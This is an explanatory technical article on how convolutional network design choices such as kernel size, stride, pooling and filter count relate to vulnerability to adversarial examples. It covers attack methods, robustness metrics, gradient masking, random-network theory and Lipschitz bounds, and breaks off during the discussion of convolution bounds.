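# How kernel size, stride, pooling and filter count affect a convolutional network's vulnerability to adversarial examples

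## Convolutional layers and how vulnerability is measured

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model that classifies images by sliding small grids of learned weights across them. It computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. Researchers have known since 2013 that a change to the image too small for a person to notice can change the prediction. An image with such a change is called an adversarial example.

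The size of the change needed to fool a network varies between networks. It depends heavily on training and may also depend on architecture. The designer of a convolutional network chooses the size of the kernels, the stride at which they move, the pooling that shrinks the intermediate results, and the number of filters. These settings determine which pixels feed into which later values, so we can reasonably expect them to affect how far a small change in the pixels spreads through the network.

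### What a convolutional layer computes

A grey image is a grid of numbers, one per pixel, and a colour image is three such grids, called channels. A convolutional layer slides a small square of weights, the kernel, over the input. At each position it multiplies each weight by the value underneath, sums the products, adds a constant (the bias), and writes the result into an output grid, the feature map. The kernel size k is the width of the square in pixels, and the stride s is the number of pixels the kernel moves between positions. Padding is a border of zeros, p wide, on each side of the input, which designers often add so that the output does not shrink.

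A convolutional layer learns many kernels, or filters, and each one produces its own feature map, so a layer with 32 filters outputs 32 channels. Each filter in the next layer then needs a k × k grid of weights for each of those channels. In a fully connected layer, every input has its own weight to every output. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) notes that a convolutional layer differs in two ways: each output depends only on a local patch, and the same weights are used at every location. A nonlinear function usually follows, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

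Pooling layers also have a sliding window, of width m, but no learned weights. Max pooling keeps the largest value in the window, and average pooling keeps the mean. The window usually moves by its own width, so the patches do not overlap. A convolution with a stride above 1 also shrinks the map. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) points out that a convolution with stride 2 gives the same values as one with stride 1 followed by removing every second row and column.

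For an input n pixels wide, the output width is

floor((n + 2p − k)/s) + 1

and the same formula covers pooling, with m in place of k and p = 0. The floor function rounds down. When the last step does not fit, the leftover pixels at the edge drop out of the computation.

The receptive field of a value deep in the network is the patch of the original image that can influence it. Each layer with kernel size k widens the receptive field by (k − 1) times the product of the strides of all earlier layers.

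*Can Intelligent Hyperparameter Selection Improve Resistance to Adversarial Examples?* (Burkard and Lagesse, 2019) uses a small network as its control, modelled on LeNet, an early design for recognising handwritten digits. The network has two convolutional layers with 5 × 5 kernels and stride 1, the first with 32 filters and the second with 64. Each convolutional layer is followed by 2 × 2 max pooling. The last two layers are a fully connected layer of 500 units and an output layer with ten scores, one per digit. The input images, from the MNIST collection, are 28 × 28 pixels.

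Assume no padding. The first convolution gives maps of width (28 − 5)/1 + 1 = 24, and pooling halves that to 12. The second convolution gives 12 − 5 + 1 = 8, and pooling halves that to 4. The fully connected layer therefore receives 4 × 4 × 64 = 1,024 values. The parameter count is 26 × 32 = 832 for the first convolution, (25 × 32 + 1) × 64 = 51,264 for the second, 1,025 × 500 = 512,500 for the fully connected layer and 501 × 10 = 5,010 for the output, or 569,606 in all. The same arithmetic gives these results when one setting changes:

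| Change to the control | Map widths after convolution 1, pooling 1, convolution 2, pooling 2 | Final receptive field (pixels) | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24, 12, 8, 4 | 16 | 569,606 |
| Stride 2 in the first convolution | 12, 6, 2, 1 | 27 | 89,606 |
| 3 × 3 kernels in both convolutions | 26, 13, 11, 5 | 10 | 824,326 |
| First pooling window 3 × 3, stride 3 | 24, 8, 4, 2 | 22 | 185,606 |
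| Twice as many filters in both convolutions | 24, 12, 8, 4 | 16 | 1,236,102 |

Doubling one stride removes 84% of the parameters and expands the final receptive field to nearly the whole image. Shrinking the kernels makes the network larger because the maps that reach the fully connected layer are wider. Adding filters more than doubles the parameter count without changing the map sizes. Changing one setting therefore changes several properties of the network at once, and any of them could cause a difference in vulnerability.

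### Adversarial examples and the attacks that find them

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adversarial example as an input that is close to the original image under some distance but that the network assigns to a class other than the true one. Researchers working with images mostly measure this distance with one of two norms. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel.

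The two norms can rank perturbations differently. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.1 gives an ℓ∞ size of 0.1 and an ℓ2 size of 0.1 × 28 = 2.8. Turning one black pixel white gives a size of 1 under both norms. Interpreting a perturbation budget ε therefore requires knowing the norm and, for ℓ2, the number of pixels in the image. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, or about 0.031.

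Most attacks assume a white-box attacker, who knows the architecture and all the weights and can therefore compute the input gradient. This is the derivative of the loss, or of a score, with respect to each pixel. Training minimises the loss, which is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced, takes one step. It computes the gradient of the loss and shifts every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

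x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss)

This is the best possible ℓ∞ perturbation if the loss is linear in the pixels, and crude otherwise. It still made one network in the paper misclassify 89.4% of the perturbed images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) applies FGSM repeatedly in smaller steps. After each step, it projects the image back into the set of images the budget allows and recomputes the gradient there. It often starts from a random point in that set. Both FGSM and PGD try to maximize the loss within a given budget ε and do not try to make the perturbation smaller than ε.

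The ℓ2 attack in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) looks for the smallest perturbation. It minimises the squared ℓ2 length of the perturbation plus c times a penalty, where the penalty is the amount by which the highest competing score exceeds the score of a chosen target class. The attack fails if c is too small and finds a longer perturbation than necessary if c is too large. Carlini and Wagner therefore chose c by binary search. In their comparison of penalties, they used 20 rounds of up to 10,000 optimisation steps each. To get the distance to the nearest wrong class, one runs the attack against each wrong class in turn and keeps the shortest result.

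*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) presents AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One uses the standard loss, and the other uses a loss that does not change when all scores are multiplied by the same factor. The third attack, FAB, uses gradients to search for small perturbations. The fourth, Square Attack, makes up to 5,000 queries and uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models, and for 13 of them it found robust accuracy more than ten percentage points lower than reported.

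### Adversarial distance and robust accuracy

Experiments on architecture measure vulnerability by either adversarial distance or robust accuracy. Adversarial distance is the size of the smallest perturbation an attack finds that makes the network misclassify an image, averaged over images. Burkard and Lagesse use it for their digit classifiers. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under attack with a fixed perturbation budget ε. These are the images that the network classifies correctly without an attack and whose individual adversarial distances exceed ε.

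Mean distance, median distance and accuracy at a fixed perturbation budget can rank the same two networks differently. Suppose the smallest perturbations that cause misclassification have sizes 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 4 and 4 on five images for network A, and size 1 on all five for network B. A has the larger mean (1.84 against 1), but B has the larger median (1 against 0.4). At a budget of 0.5, B still classifies all the images correctly and A classifies 40% correctly. At a budget of 2, A still classifies 40% correctly and B classifies none correctly.

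*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) therefore recommends plotting accuracy against the whole range of budgets. For attacks that have no budget, it recommends the mean or median distance as the best single measure. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) goes further and treats the curve as the main thing to measure in any evaluation, and robust accuracy at one budget as a single point on it. Much of the older work on kernel size and pooling reports only one such point or only a mean distance.

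Definitions also differ, to a smaller extent, in how they treat images the network already misclassifies. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) defines vulnerability at budget ε as the probability that some perturbation within the budget changes the predicted class, whether or not the original prediction was right. This is not the same as one minus robust accuracy for a classifier that makes many errors on clean images. Average distances can also depend on whether misclassified images are included, because each has a distance of zero.

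Every measured distance is also only an upper bound. Finding the true minimum is a non-convex and NP-hard problem, as *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) notes, so an attack can show that an adversarial example exists at some distance but not that no closer one exists. The choice of attack can matter more than the choice of network. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) measured the same LeNet on MNIST with three attacks and expressed the average perturbation as a fraction of the image's norm. Their method gave 0.20, an older optimisation method gave 0.25, and FGSM, at the smallest ε that fooled 90% of the images, gave 1.0. A weak attack can also hide differences between networks. On CIFAR-10, a LeNet appeared 30% more robust than a second architecture under their attack, but only 8% more robust under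 FGSM.

### The margin-over-gradient estimate

A short derivation connects adversarial distance to quantities that one can compute at the clean image. Let z_c be the score of the correct class and z_j the score of some other class, before any conversion to probabilities, and let g(x) = z_c(x) − z_j(x). The network prefers c to j as long as g is positive. For a small perturbation δ,

g(x + δ) ≈ g(x) + ∇g(x) · δ

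The prediction flips when the right-hand side reaches zero, so δ must satisfy ∇g(x) · δ = −g(x). Among all perturbations that do, the shortest in ℓ2 points straight against the gradient, since any sideways component adds length without lowering g. Its length is

distance ≈ g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖₂

The attacker can choose the class, so the estimate for the image is the smallest of these ratios over all j. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues show that this formula is exact for linear classifiers, and their attack applies it repeatedly, recomputing the gradient after each step. *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (Jakubovitz and Giryes, 2018) gives it as a first-order approximation for deep networks. For ℓ∞ perturbations, the denominator is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries instead of its Euclidean length.

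The numerator is the margin if j is the runner-up class. The runner-up usually has the nearest boundary, though the boundary with a lower-scoring class can be closer if the gradient toward that class is steep.

A network with a margin of 4 and a gradient norm of 8 has an estimated distance of 4/8 = 0.5. Doubling all the weights and biases of its last layer doubles every score, so the margin becomes 8, the gradient norm becomes 16, and the estimated distance is still 0.5. The network's robustness hasn't changed, because it predicts the same class as before for every possible image. Halving the weights and biases would likewise halve the gradient norm without making the network more robust. A study that finds smaller gradients after a change of stride or pooling therefore also has to measure the margin to estimate the distance.

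The gradient of the loss is an even less reliable guide. With two classes and the standard cross-entropy loss, its norm equals ‖∇g‖ times the probability that the network gives the wrong class. Doubling the scores raises a margin of 4 to 8, which lowers that probability from about 0.018 to 0.00034. The norm of the loss gradient then falls from 0.144 to 0.0054, a factor of 27, although no prediction changes. This matters because much of the theory works with the loss. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show that an attack of size ε raises the loss by roughly ε times a norm of its gradient.

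A straight-line approximation is quite reliable for networks with ordinary training. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (2017) found excellent agreement between the linear prediction and the actual scores for small ε. The prediction also gave a good estimate of the budget at which the top two scores cross. Carlini and Wagner found that the target class's score changes almost linearly between an image and its adversarial example, with a correlation above 0.9 over 1,000 test images from each of two datasets.

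The gradient at the clean image can also miss differences between networks that appear at perturbed images. Jakubovitz and Giryes averaged the overall size of the score gradients in MNIST networks. At clean images, the average was 0.14 without any defence and 0.141 after adversarial training. At perturbed images, it was 0.188 without any defence and 0.143 after adversarial training.

### Gradient masking

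A model shows gradient masking when it appears robust only because its gradients don't lead the attack to the adversarial examples nearby. The doubled scores above are a mild case. Croce and Hein describe a severe one, a CIFAR-10 model whose scores were so large that almost every entry of the loss gradient was rounded to exactly zero. This left PGD with almost no gradient to follow, so the measured robust accuracy was high. Dividing all scores by a constant, which doesn't change any prediction, was enough to make the measurement much lower and much more accurate.

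Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a single 2018 conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. With attacks that worked around the masking, they broke six of the seven completely and one partially. They also observe that a network's design can cause masking unintentionally. Comparisons of architectures are therefore open to the same error as defence papers, since a new pooling rule or stride might make the gradients less useful to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples.

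They list five warning signs. *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) works through all five for one defended network, which passes:

| Warning sign | Why it points to masking | Accuracy of the defended network |
|---|---|---|
| A single-step attack does better than an iterated one | The iterated attack has more chances and must have got stuck | 76.81% after one PGD step, 44.83% after 40 |
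| A black-box attack, without access to the gradients, does better than a white-box one | Less information should not help | 70.13% under examples made on another network, 44.83% under direct attack |
| An attack with no limit on size fails on some images | Without a limit, success is always possible | 0% |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss | The gradient should be a better guide than chance | 100,000 random points around each surviving image produced none |
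| A larger budget does not raise the success rate | The larger set contains the smaller one | 44.83%, 26.59%, 14.66% and 8.12% at ε of 8, 16, 32 and 64 over 255 |

A network can pass these checks and still have an incorrect PGD figure. AutoAttack reduced the same network's accuracy to 39.43%, more than five points below the result of 40 PGD steps. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) adds another warning sign, a large gap between a reasonable single-step attack and stronger ones. It attributes such a gap to the gradient at the image pointing in a useless direction. By that standard, the 32-point gap in the first row looks suspicious, unless the single step was too short to use the full perturbation budget.

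### Training and the cost in clean accuracy

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to minimise the average loss on unperturbed images. Adversarial training replaces each image with a perturbed version that an attack has just computed against the current weights. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes this as a min-max problem, in which an inner search finds the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most and an outer step changes the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image. The inner search has to be reasonably good. Networks trained on FGSM examples turned out to be weak against PGD, so PGD became the standard choice. In tests by Athalye and colleagues, PGD-based adversarial training kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, while several other defences fell to zero.

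After ordinary training, robust accuracy at that budget is usually at or near zero for every architecture, so it can't be used to compare them. Studies of ordinarily trained networks have to use much smaller budgets, or measure adversarial distance instead, to detect differences between kernels or pooling rules.

Increasing robustness commonly reduces clean accuracy, the share of unperturbed images that the network classifies correctly. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* (2023) describes the best available compromises as a Pareto frontier, a curve along which robustness can't increase without reducing accuracy. One architecture can reach many points on its curve. A larger training budget usually moves it toward robustness, as does stopping training earlier. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues observed that continuing to train after the training loss had stopped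 falling could still increase test accuracy while severely damaging robustness.

Suppose a baseline network has 95% clean and 40% robust accuracy, and the same network with a different pooling layer has 91% and 44%. If the baseline also reaches 91% and 44% when trained with a larger budget, the new layer has only produced a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy that was already available. If the baseline reaches only 41% robust accuracy at 91% clean accuracy, the new layer has improved the trade-off and is a better design for anyone willing to accept 91% clean accuracy. Distinguishing these cases requires results from several training settings for each architecture, or at least a comparison at equal clean accuracy.

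## Theory of gradient size under stride, pooling and image resolution

The margin-over-gradient estimate implies that an architectural choice that shrinks the input gradient makes a network more robust, unless the margin shrinks by at least the same proportion. In 2019, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues calculated the size of this gradient in an untrained network with random weights. They found that it depends on the number of pixels and on average pooling, but not on kernel size, stride or the number of filters.

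### How much an attack raises the loss

Write ∇L for the gradient of the loss with respect to the input values. A small perturbation δ changes the loss by about ∇L · δ, and the attacker picks the δ that makes this product largest within the budget ε. Under an ℓ2 budget, the best δ points along the gradient and raises the loss by ε‖∇L‖₂. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the best δ is the FGSM step, and the loss rises by ε‖∇L‖₁, where the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. For an ℓp budget in general,

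rise in loss ≈ ε · ‖∇L‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

Mathematicians call the ℓq norm the dual of the ℓp norm.

Comparing images of different sizes also requires a rule for how ε scales with size. Let d be the number of input values (pixels times channels). For a fixed change per input value, the ℓ2 size of a perturbation grows as √d, while its ℓ∞ size stays the same. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues therefore let the ℓp budget ε grow as d^(1/p), which keeps the change per pixel constant.

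They tested the formula on CIFAR-10 using one architecture with six convolutional layers, trained with several defences at many strengths. Networks with the same average gradient norm were about equally vulnerable, whichever defence was used. Switching to other attacks, including FGSM and DeepFool, changed the measured vulnerability but not its relation to the gradient. This is good evidence that gradients cause much of the vulnerability, but weaker evidence that gradient norms can be used to rank different architectures, because the test did not vary the architecture and margins may differ between designs.

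### One neuron with many inputs

Suppose a network consists of one neuron that multiplies each of its d inputs by a weight and sums the results. Its gradient with respect to the inputs is the list of weights. Standard initialisation draws these weights at random with mean zero and variance inversely proportional to d, which keeps signals at about the same size from layer to layer. A typical weight therefore has a magnitude of about 1/√d.

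In an ℓ∞ attack of size ε, the change to each of the d inputs moves the output by about ε/√d, and the signs of the changes make all these contributions add up to d × ε/√d = ε√d. Random noise of the same size moves the output by only about ε, whatever d is, because most of the contributions cancel. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has d = 3,072 and √d ≈ 55. At 256 × 256 pixels, √d ≈ 443, so the same change per pixel has eight times the effect.

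*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* had predicted growth in proportion to d itself, but did not account for typical weights getting smaller as the number of inputs grows. Smaller initial weights would not solve the problem, because in a deep network they would shrink the signal so much that training fails.

### Counting paths through a deep network

In a deep network, the gradient of a class score with respect to one pixel is a sum over paths. Each path runs from the pixel through one neuron per layer to the score. A path contributes the product of its weights if every ReLU on it is active, and zero otherwise.

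Because the weights are random, we calculate the expected square of this sum. The cross terms between different paths average to zero because the weights have mean zero and are uncorrelated, which leaves only the squares of the individual paths. A neuron with m inputs has weights of variance 2/m under He initialisation, the standard scheme for ReLU networks, and its ReLU is active half the time. Each neuron on a path therefore multiplies the path's expected square by 2/m × 1/2 = 1/m.

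In a fully connected network with hidden layers of 500 and 100 neurons, each pixel has 500 × 100 paths to a given score. Each path contributes 1/(d × 500 × 100), so the total is 1/d. Widening a layer adds paths but shrinks each path's contribution in the same proportion, so the total does not change.

Convolutions behave in the same way. Take a grey image n pixels wide, so that d = n², one convolutional layer with F filters of size k and stride s, and a fully connected output. Ignoring the borders, a pixel lies under (k/s)² kernel positions on average, which gives it F(k/s)² paths. The convolution contributes 1/k² to each path. The output neuron has F(n/s)² inputs and contributes one over that number. The expected square is

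F(k/s)² × 1/k² × 1/(F(n/s)²) = 1/n² = 1/d

A larger kernel gives each pixel more paths to the output but makes each weight smaller. More filters also add paths and shrink the output weights. A larger stride removes paths, but it leaves the output neuron with fewer inputs and so larger weights. In all three cases, the effects of path count and weight size on gradient size cancel.

The general proof uses a random walk that starts at the score and moves backwards, choosing among each neuron's inputs with equal probability. The probability of each path is the product of the 1/m factors along it, and every path ends at an input value. The expected squares of the gradient entries therefore sum to 1, so the ℓ2 norm of the score gradient does not depend on d. If all entries contribute equally to this sum, each has a size of about 1/√d and the ℓ1 norm is about √d.

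According to Corollary 6 of the paper, in any sequence of convolutional and fully connected layers with ReLUs, strided or not, the entries of the score gradient scale as 1/√d. The loss gradient is a weighted combination of score gradients, so it scales in the same way, and the first-order damage from an attack in any ℓp norm grows as √d. Initialisation keeps the scores at about the same size for every d, so the margin does not grow to compensate, and the estimated ℓ∞ distance falls as 1/√d.

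The equal sharing is only approximate. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues write that it is exact in strided layers if the layer's width is a multiple of the stride, but the kernel size has to be a multiple of the stride too. For example, a 3 × 3 kernel with stride 2 covers some pixels once, some twice and some four times. For one such layer, this unevenness lowers the ℓ1 norm by about 3%, which hardly affects the corollary.

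### Why average pooling is an exception

An average pool over a values multiplies each of them by a fixed weight of 1/a. Its contribution to the expected square is therefore 1/a², where a layer with random weights and the same number of inputs would contribute 1/a. Each average pool divides the expected square by an extra factor of a, and so divides the gradient norm by √a. Theorem 11 states this for a network whose pools do not overlap and average over a₁, …, aₙ values:

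‖gradient of a score‖₂ ∝ 1/√(a₁ · a₂ · … · aₙ)

A 2 × 2 average-pooling layer averages four values, so three such layers reduce the gradient norm by a factor of √(4 × 4 × 4) = 8 compared with no pooling. Three convolutions with stride 2 shrink the feature maps by the same amount but leave the gradient norm unchanged. The theorem does not cover max pooling, which passes the full gradient to only one value in each window.

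If average pools alone reduce every map to a single value, the product under the root equals the number of pixels, and the ℓ1 norm of the gradient no longer grows with image size. The norm is still not zero, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues overstate the result when they say that such a network should be completely robust.

The theorem also describes only the gradient in the margin-over-gradient estimate. Averaging can shrink the scores too, which reduces the margin. If neighbouring values are nearly equal, as in smooth parts of an image, their average is about as large as each of them. The margin then stays about the same while the gradient halves, so one 2 × 2 pool doubles the estimated distance. If the four values after a ReLU are independent, their average has about 0.70 times the typical size of one value. The gradient still halves, so the estimated distance grows by about 40%. Average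 pooling should therefore help a random network, but by less than one would predict from the gradient alone.

*Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, 2020) directly bounds the distance from an image to the nearest change of class. The theorem covers random networks with any combination of convolutions, fully connected layers, pooling and skip connections, in the limit of infinitely many filters per layer. With high probability, and ignoring logarithmic factors, this distance is at least about 1/√d times the norm of the image, which agrees with the √d law.

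Pooling weakens their guarantee by the square root of the factor by which the network reduces the number of pixels. For three 2 × 2 pools, that is √64 = 8, the same factor as in Theorem 11, but in the opposite direction. The two results are compatible because the guarantee is a lower bound, which must hold even for images where pooling weakens the score but passes on the full perturbation. A typical image can be more robust than the bound guarantees, but the bound does not support the claim that pooling protects every image.

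*Understanding Adversarial Robustness from Feature Maps of Convolutional Layers* (2022) argues for larger feature maps before the pooling layer and reports a small experiment that favours average pooling over max pooling. The experiment sent uniform noise of up to 0.1 per input value through randomly initialised networks with four convolutional layers, and the resulting change was smaller after average pooling than after max pooling. Noise is a much easier test than an attack, for the reason shown in the single-neuron example.

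### What training does to the assumptions

| Assumption | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Each ReLU is active half the time, independently of the weights | Good approximation | Fails |
| Each path passes through a layer at most once | Holds by design | Holds |
| Weights have mean zero and variance 2/(number of inputs) | Holds, except for average pools and residual connections | Fails |
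| Weights in different layers are independent | Holds | Fails |
| Different weights of the same neuron are uncorrelated | Holds | Fails |
| Every input value has the same set of paths to the score | Nearly holds | Unchanged |

The assumptions about the weights are the ones that fail, because training adjusts all the weights together to fit the same images, so the cross terms between paths no longer average to zero. Theorem 11 relaxes the third assumption for average pools, but the theorems still don't cover residual connections, which add a layer's input to a later output. For trained networks, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues therefore treat the formulas as order-of-magnitude estimates that experiments have to confirm.

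*If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) derives a robustness bound that depends on the norm of the initial weights and the number of training epochs. As training gets longer, the bound gets worse and the initial weights matter less. A theory of random networks should therefore describe a briefly trained network better than a fully trained one.

### Two tests on trained networks

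In the first test, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues changed the image size but not the content. They enlarged the CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying each pixel, and trained one network for each combination of image size and adversarial training strength. All the networks had eight convolutional layers with 64 filters each, and the same number of parameters. The kernels were dilated by factors of 1, 2, 4 and 8 so that they covered the same part of the picture at every size. The networks also used max pooling, which Corollary 6 does not cover.

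After ordinary training, the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient on test images grew in proportion to √d, as the theory predicts for random weights. Vulnerability to PGD perturbations of only 0.08% of the pixel range grew with it. Clean accuracy did not depend on image size. Adversarial training slowed the growth, and with large enough training perturbations the growth disappeared, at about the point where clean accuracy began to fall.

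Enlarging an image from 32 to 256 pixels wide by copying each pixel into an 8 × 8 block adds no information. A network that first average-pooled each block would recover the original image exactly and would be no more vulnerable to ℓ∞ attacks at 256 pixels than at 32. The extra vulnerability at 256 pixels therefore comes from the network and its training.

On the training images, the gradients shrank during training and stopped depending on image size. On test images they grew, which suggests that away from the training images the networks return to something like their initial gradients. This would explain why a theory of random weights predicts the behaviour of trained networks so well here.

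Real high-resolution images contain detail that copied pixels do not, so the researchers repeated the experiment with about 80,000 ImageNet photographs in 12 classes, shrunk from 256 pixels a side. Vulnerability grew with resolution in much the same way. But under adversarial training, the full-size images gave a better trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability than the shrunken ones. Reducing the resolution before classification is therefore not the best defence when the detail is useful.

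The second test compared ways of shrinking the feature maps. The networks had six convolutional layers with 64 filters each and classified ordinary CIFAR-10 images. After every second convolution, average pooling, max pooling or a stride of 2 halved the map width. The researchers trained 20 networks of each type. The strided and max-pooling networks were clearly more vulnerable than those with average pooling. All three types had very similar accuracy on clean images, so average pooling did not simply trade accuracy for robustness.

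The gain was smaller than Theorem 11 predicts. With three 2 × 2 average pools, the gradients should be 1/8 the size of those in the strided networks. But training made the gradients of the average-pooling networks about ten times larger than at initialisation, which could cancel most of the predicted advantage. The strided networks showed no such increase. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues conclude that training violates the theory's assumptions more strongly with average pooling, but they do not explain why. Batch normalisation, which rescales each filter's outputs to a standard mean and spread, may contribute because it can undo part of the shrinking that a pool causes. The test networks used it, but the theorems do not account for it.

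Training thus preserves the direction of the effect, at least on CIFAR-10 in networks of this kind, but changes its size. The theory was more accurate for strides, because the gradients stayed close to their initial size after training.

### Later work on whether architecture matters

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues concluded that small changes to architecture may not be enough and that robustness may need new ideas. Later theory supports the √d law for random networks and makes it more precise, but also shows that the design matters in some cases.

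*Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) extends the result from a typical image to the worst one by bounding the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a network can magnify a change to any input. The random networks it covers are fully connected, with L hidden layers and no biases. After conversion to standard He initialisation, the bounds give a constant of about √(ln(eL)) for ℓ2 perturbations and √d · √(ln(eL)) for ℓ∞ perturbations. The dependence on d is the same as in the path-counting argument. Depth has very little effect, since going from 10 to 100 hidden layers raises the constant by about 30%.

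The proof requires extremely wide layers. A network with ten hidden layers that takes CIFAR-10 images would need about ten billion neurons per layer, up to an unknown constant factor. The result also does not cover convolutions.

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) proves that random convolutional ReLU networks of any constant depth have adversarial examples near a given input, for every kernel width and stride. The size of the perturbation, relative to the input, is at most about one over the square root of the number of input channels. Like Corollary 6, this bound does not depend on kernel size or stride. But it is useful only for inputs with many channels. For a colour photograph, which has three, it allows perturbations larger than the image itself.

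Depth can matter in extreme cases. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) proves that adversarial examples are inevitable in random networks of constant depth when the input has many dimensions. They become unlikely if the depth grows polynomially with the input dimension, but only because the network then computes an almost constant function. The result is therefore a limit on the theory and offers no practical design.

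Another group of theories attributes the effect to the data. If the images of a class are spread evenly enough through a high-dimensional space, most of them lie close to the boundary of any classifier, so no choice of stride or pooling could help. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested the assumption of even spread by estimating how much of the input space each class occupies. The volume shrank at least exponentially as the number of dimensions grew, and at realistic perturbation sizes the theoretical bound became meaningless. Robust classifiers might therefore exist for such images, though the finding does not prove that they do.

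The same researchers trained 192 networks on three image collections at 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, and used a PGD-style attack to search for the smallest successful ℓ2 perturbation of each image. They recorded the mean squared change per input value at which the attack succeeded on 90% of the images. Under the √d law, the total ℓ2 distance stays constant as the image grows, so this figure should fall in proportion to d, or by a factor of (400/64)² ≈ 39. For the most robust model at each size, usually an adversarially trained one, it fell by about 6 times on food photographs and over 20 times on images from ten AI generators. A weaker dependence under adversarial training fits the CIFAR-10 results. With ordinary training, the figures for the three convolutional architectures imply these factors:

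| Architecture | Food photographs | AI-generated images |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3-Small | 28 | 92 |
| ResNet-50 | 7.8 | 132 |
| EfficientNetV2-Small | 14 | 8.4 |

Vulnerability rose with resolution in every case, but the rates varied far more than they would if vulnerability depended only on d. No architecture was consistently better. By this measure, ResNet-50 lost robustness about 16 times faster than EfficientNetV2-Small on the AI-generated images, but more slowly on the food photographs.

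These networks differ in many ways and started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, so the table cannot isolate the effect of stride or pooling. Gradient masking could also explain part of the spread, since the figures come from a single type of attack. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the effect of resolution comes mainly from the data or from the networks.

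## Worst-case bounds for convolution and max pooling

The path-counting argument describes the typical gradient of a network with random weights, and training breaks its assumptions. A Lipschitz constant needs no assumptions about the weights, because it covers the worst change that any perturbation can cause. It also gives a guarantee. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, prove that if the scores of a network have an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of at most L, no ℓ2 perturbation shorter than

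margin / (√2 · L)

can change a correct prediction. The √2 allows for a perturbation that lowers the correct score and raises another one at the same time. The formula resembles the margin-over-gradient estimate, but it uses the steepest slope anywhere instead of the slope at the image. The constant of a whole network is at most the product of the constants of its layers, so the effect of kernel size and stride can be worked out for one layer at a time.

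### How kernel size and stride enter the bound

Write the weights of a convolutional layer as a matrix W with one row per filter. If the input has c channels, each row has c · k² entries. At every position, the layer multiplies one patch of its input by W. The spectral norm ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector, so a change δᵢ to patch i changes the outputs at that position by at most ‖W‖ · ‖δᵢ‖. Squaring and adding over all positions gives

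‖change in output‖² ≤ ‖W‖² · Σᵢ ‖δᵢ‖²

The sum on the right counts the change to each pixel once for every window that contains the pixel. Along one dimension, at most ceil(k/s) windows contain a given pixel, where ceil rounds up. In two dimensions the number is at most ceil(k/s)², and taking the square root gives

‖W‖ ≤ Lipschitz constant of the layer ≤ ceil(k/s) · ‖W‖

The lower bound holds because the convolution can lengthen even a perturbation confined to one patch by a factor of ‖W‖. Tsuzuku and colleagues proved both bounds. An earlier version of the upper bound ignored the stride and had a factor of k.

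With 3 × 3 kernels and stride 1, each pixel falls in up to nine windows, so the factor is 3. With 7 × 7 kernels and stride 2, each pixel falls in three or four windows per dimension, so the factor is 4. With 4 × 4 kernels and stride 4, the windows do not overlap, so the factor is 1, the two bounds are equal, and the constant is exactly ‖W‖. *LEAN* (2020), a paper on removing unneeded filters, derives the special case of a single 2 × 2 filter with stride 2 and one input channel, whose constant is the square root of the sum of its squared weights.

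The upper bound is loose unless all the windows that contain a pixel respond as strongly as possible to the same perturbation. For a single 3 × 3 filter on a greyscale image, if all nine weights are 1/9, ‖W‖ is 1/3 and the bound is 1. That bound is exact because brightening the whole image brightens the output equally. If the central weight is 1 and the others are 0, the layer copies the image, so its constant is 1, but the bound is 3.

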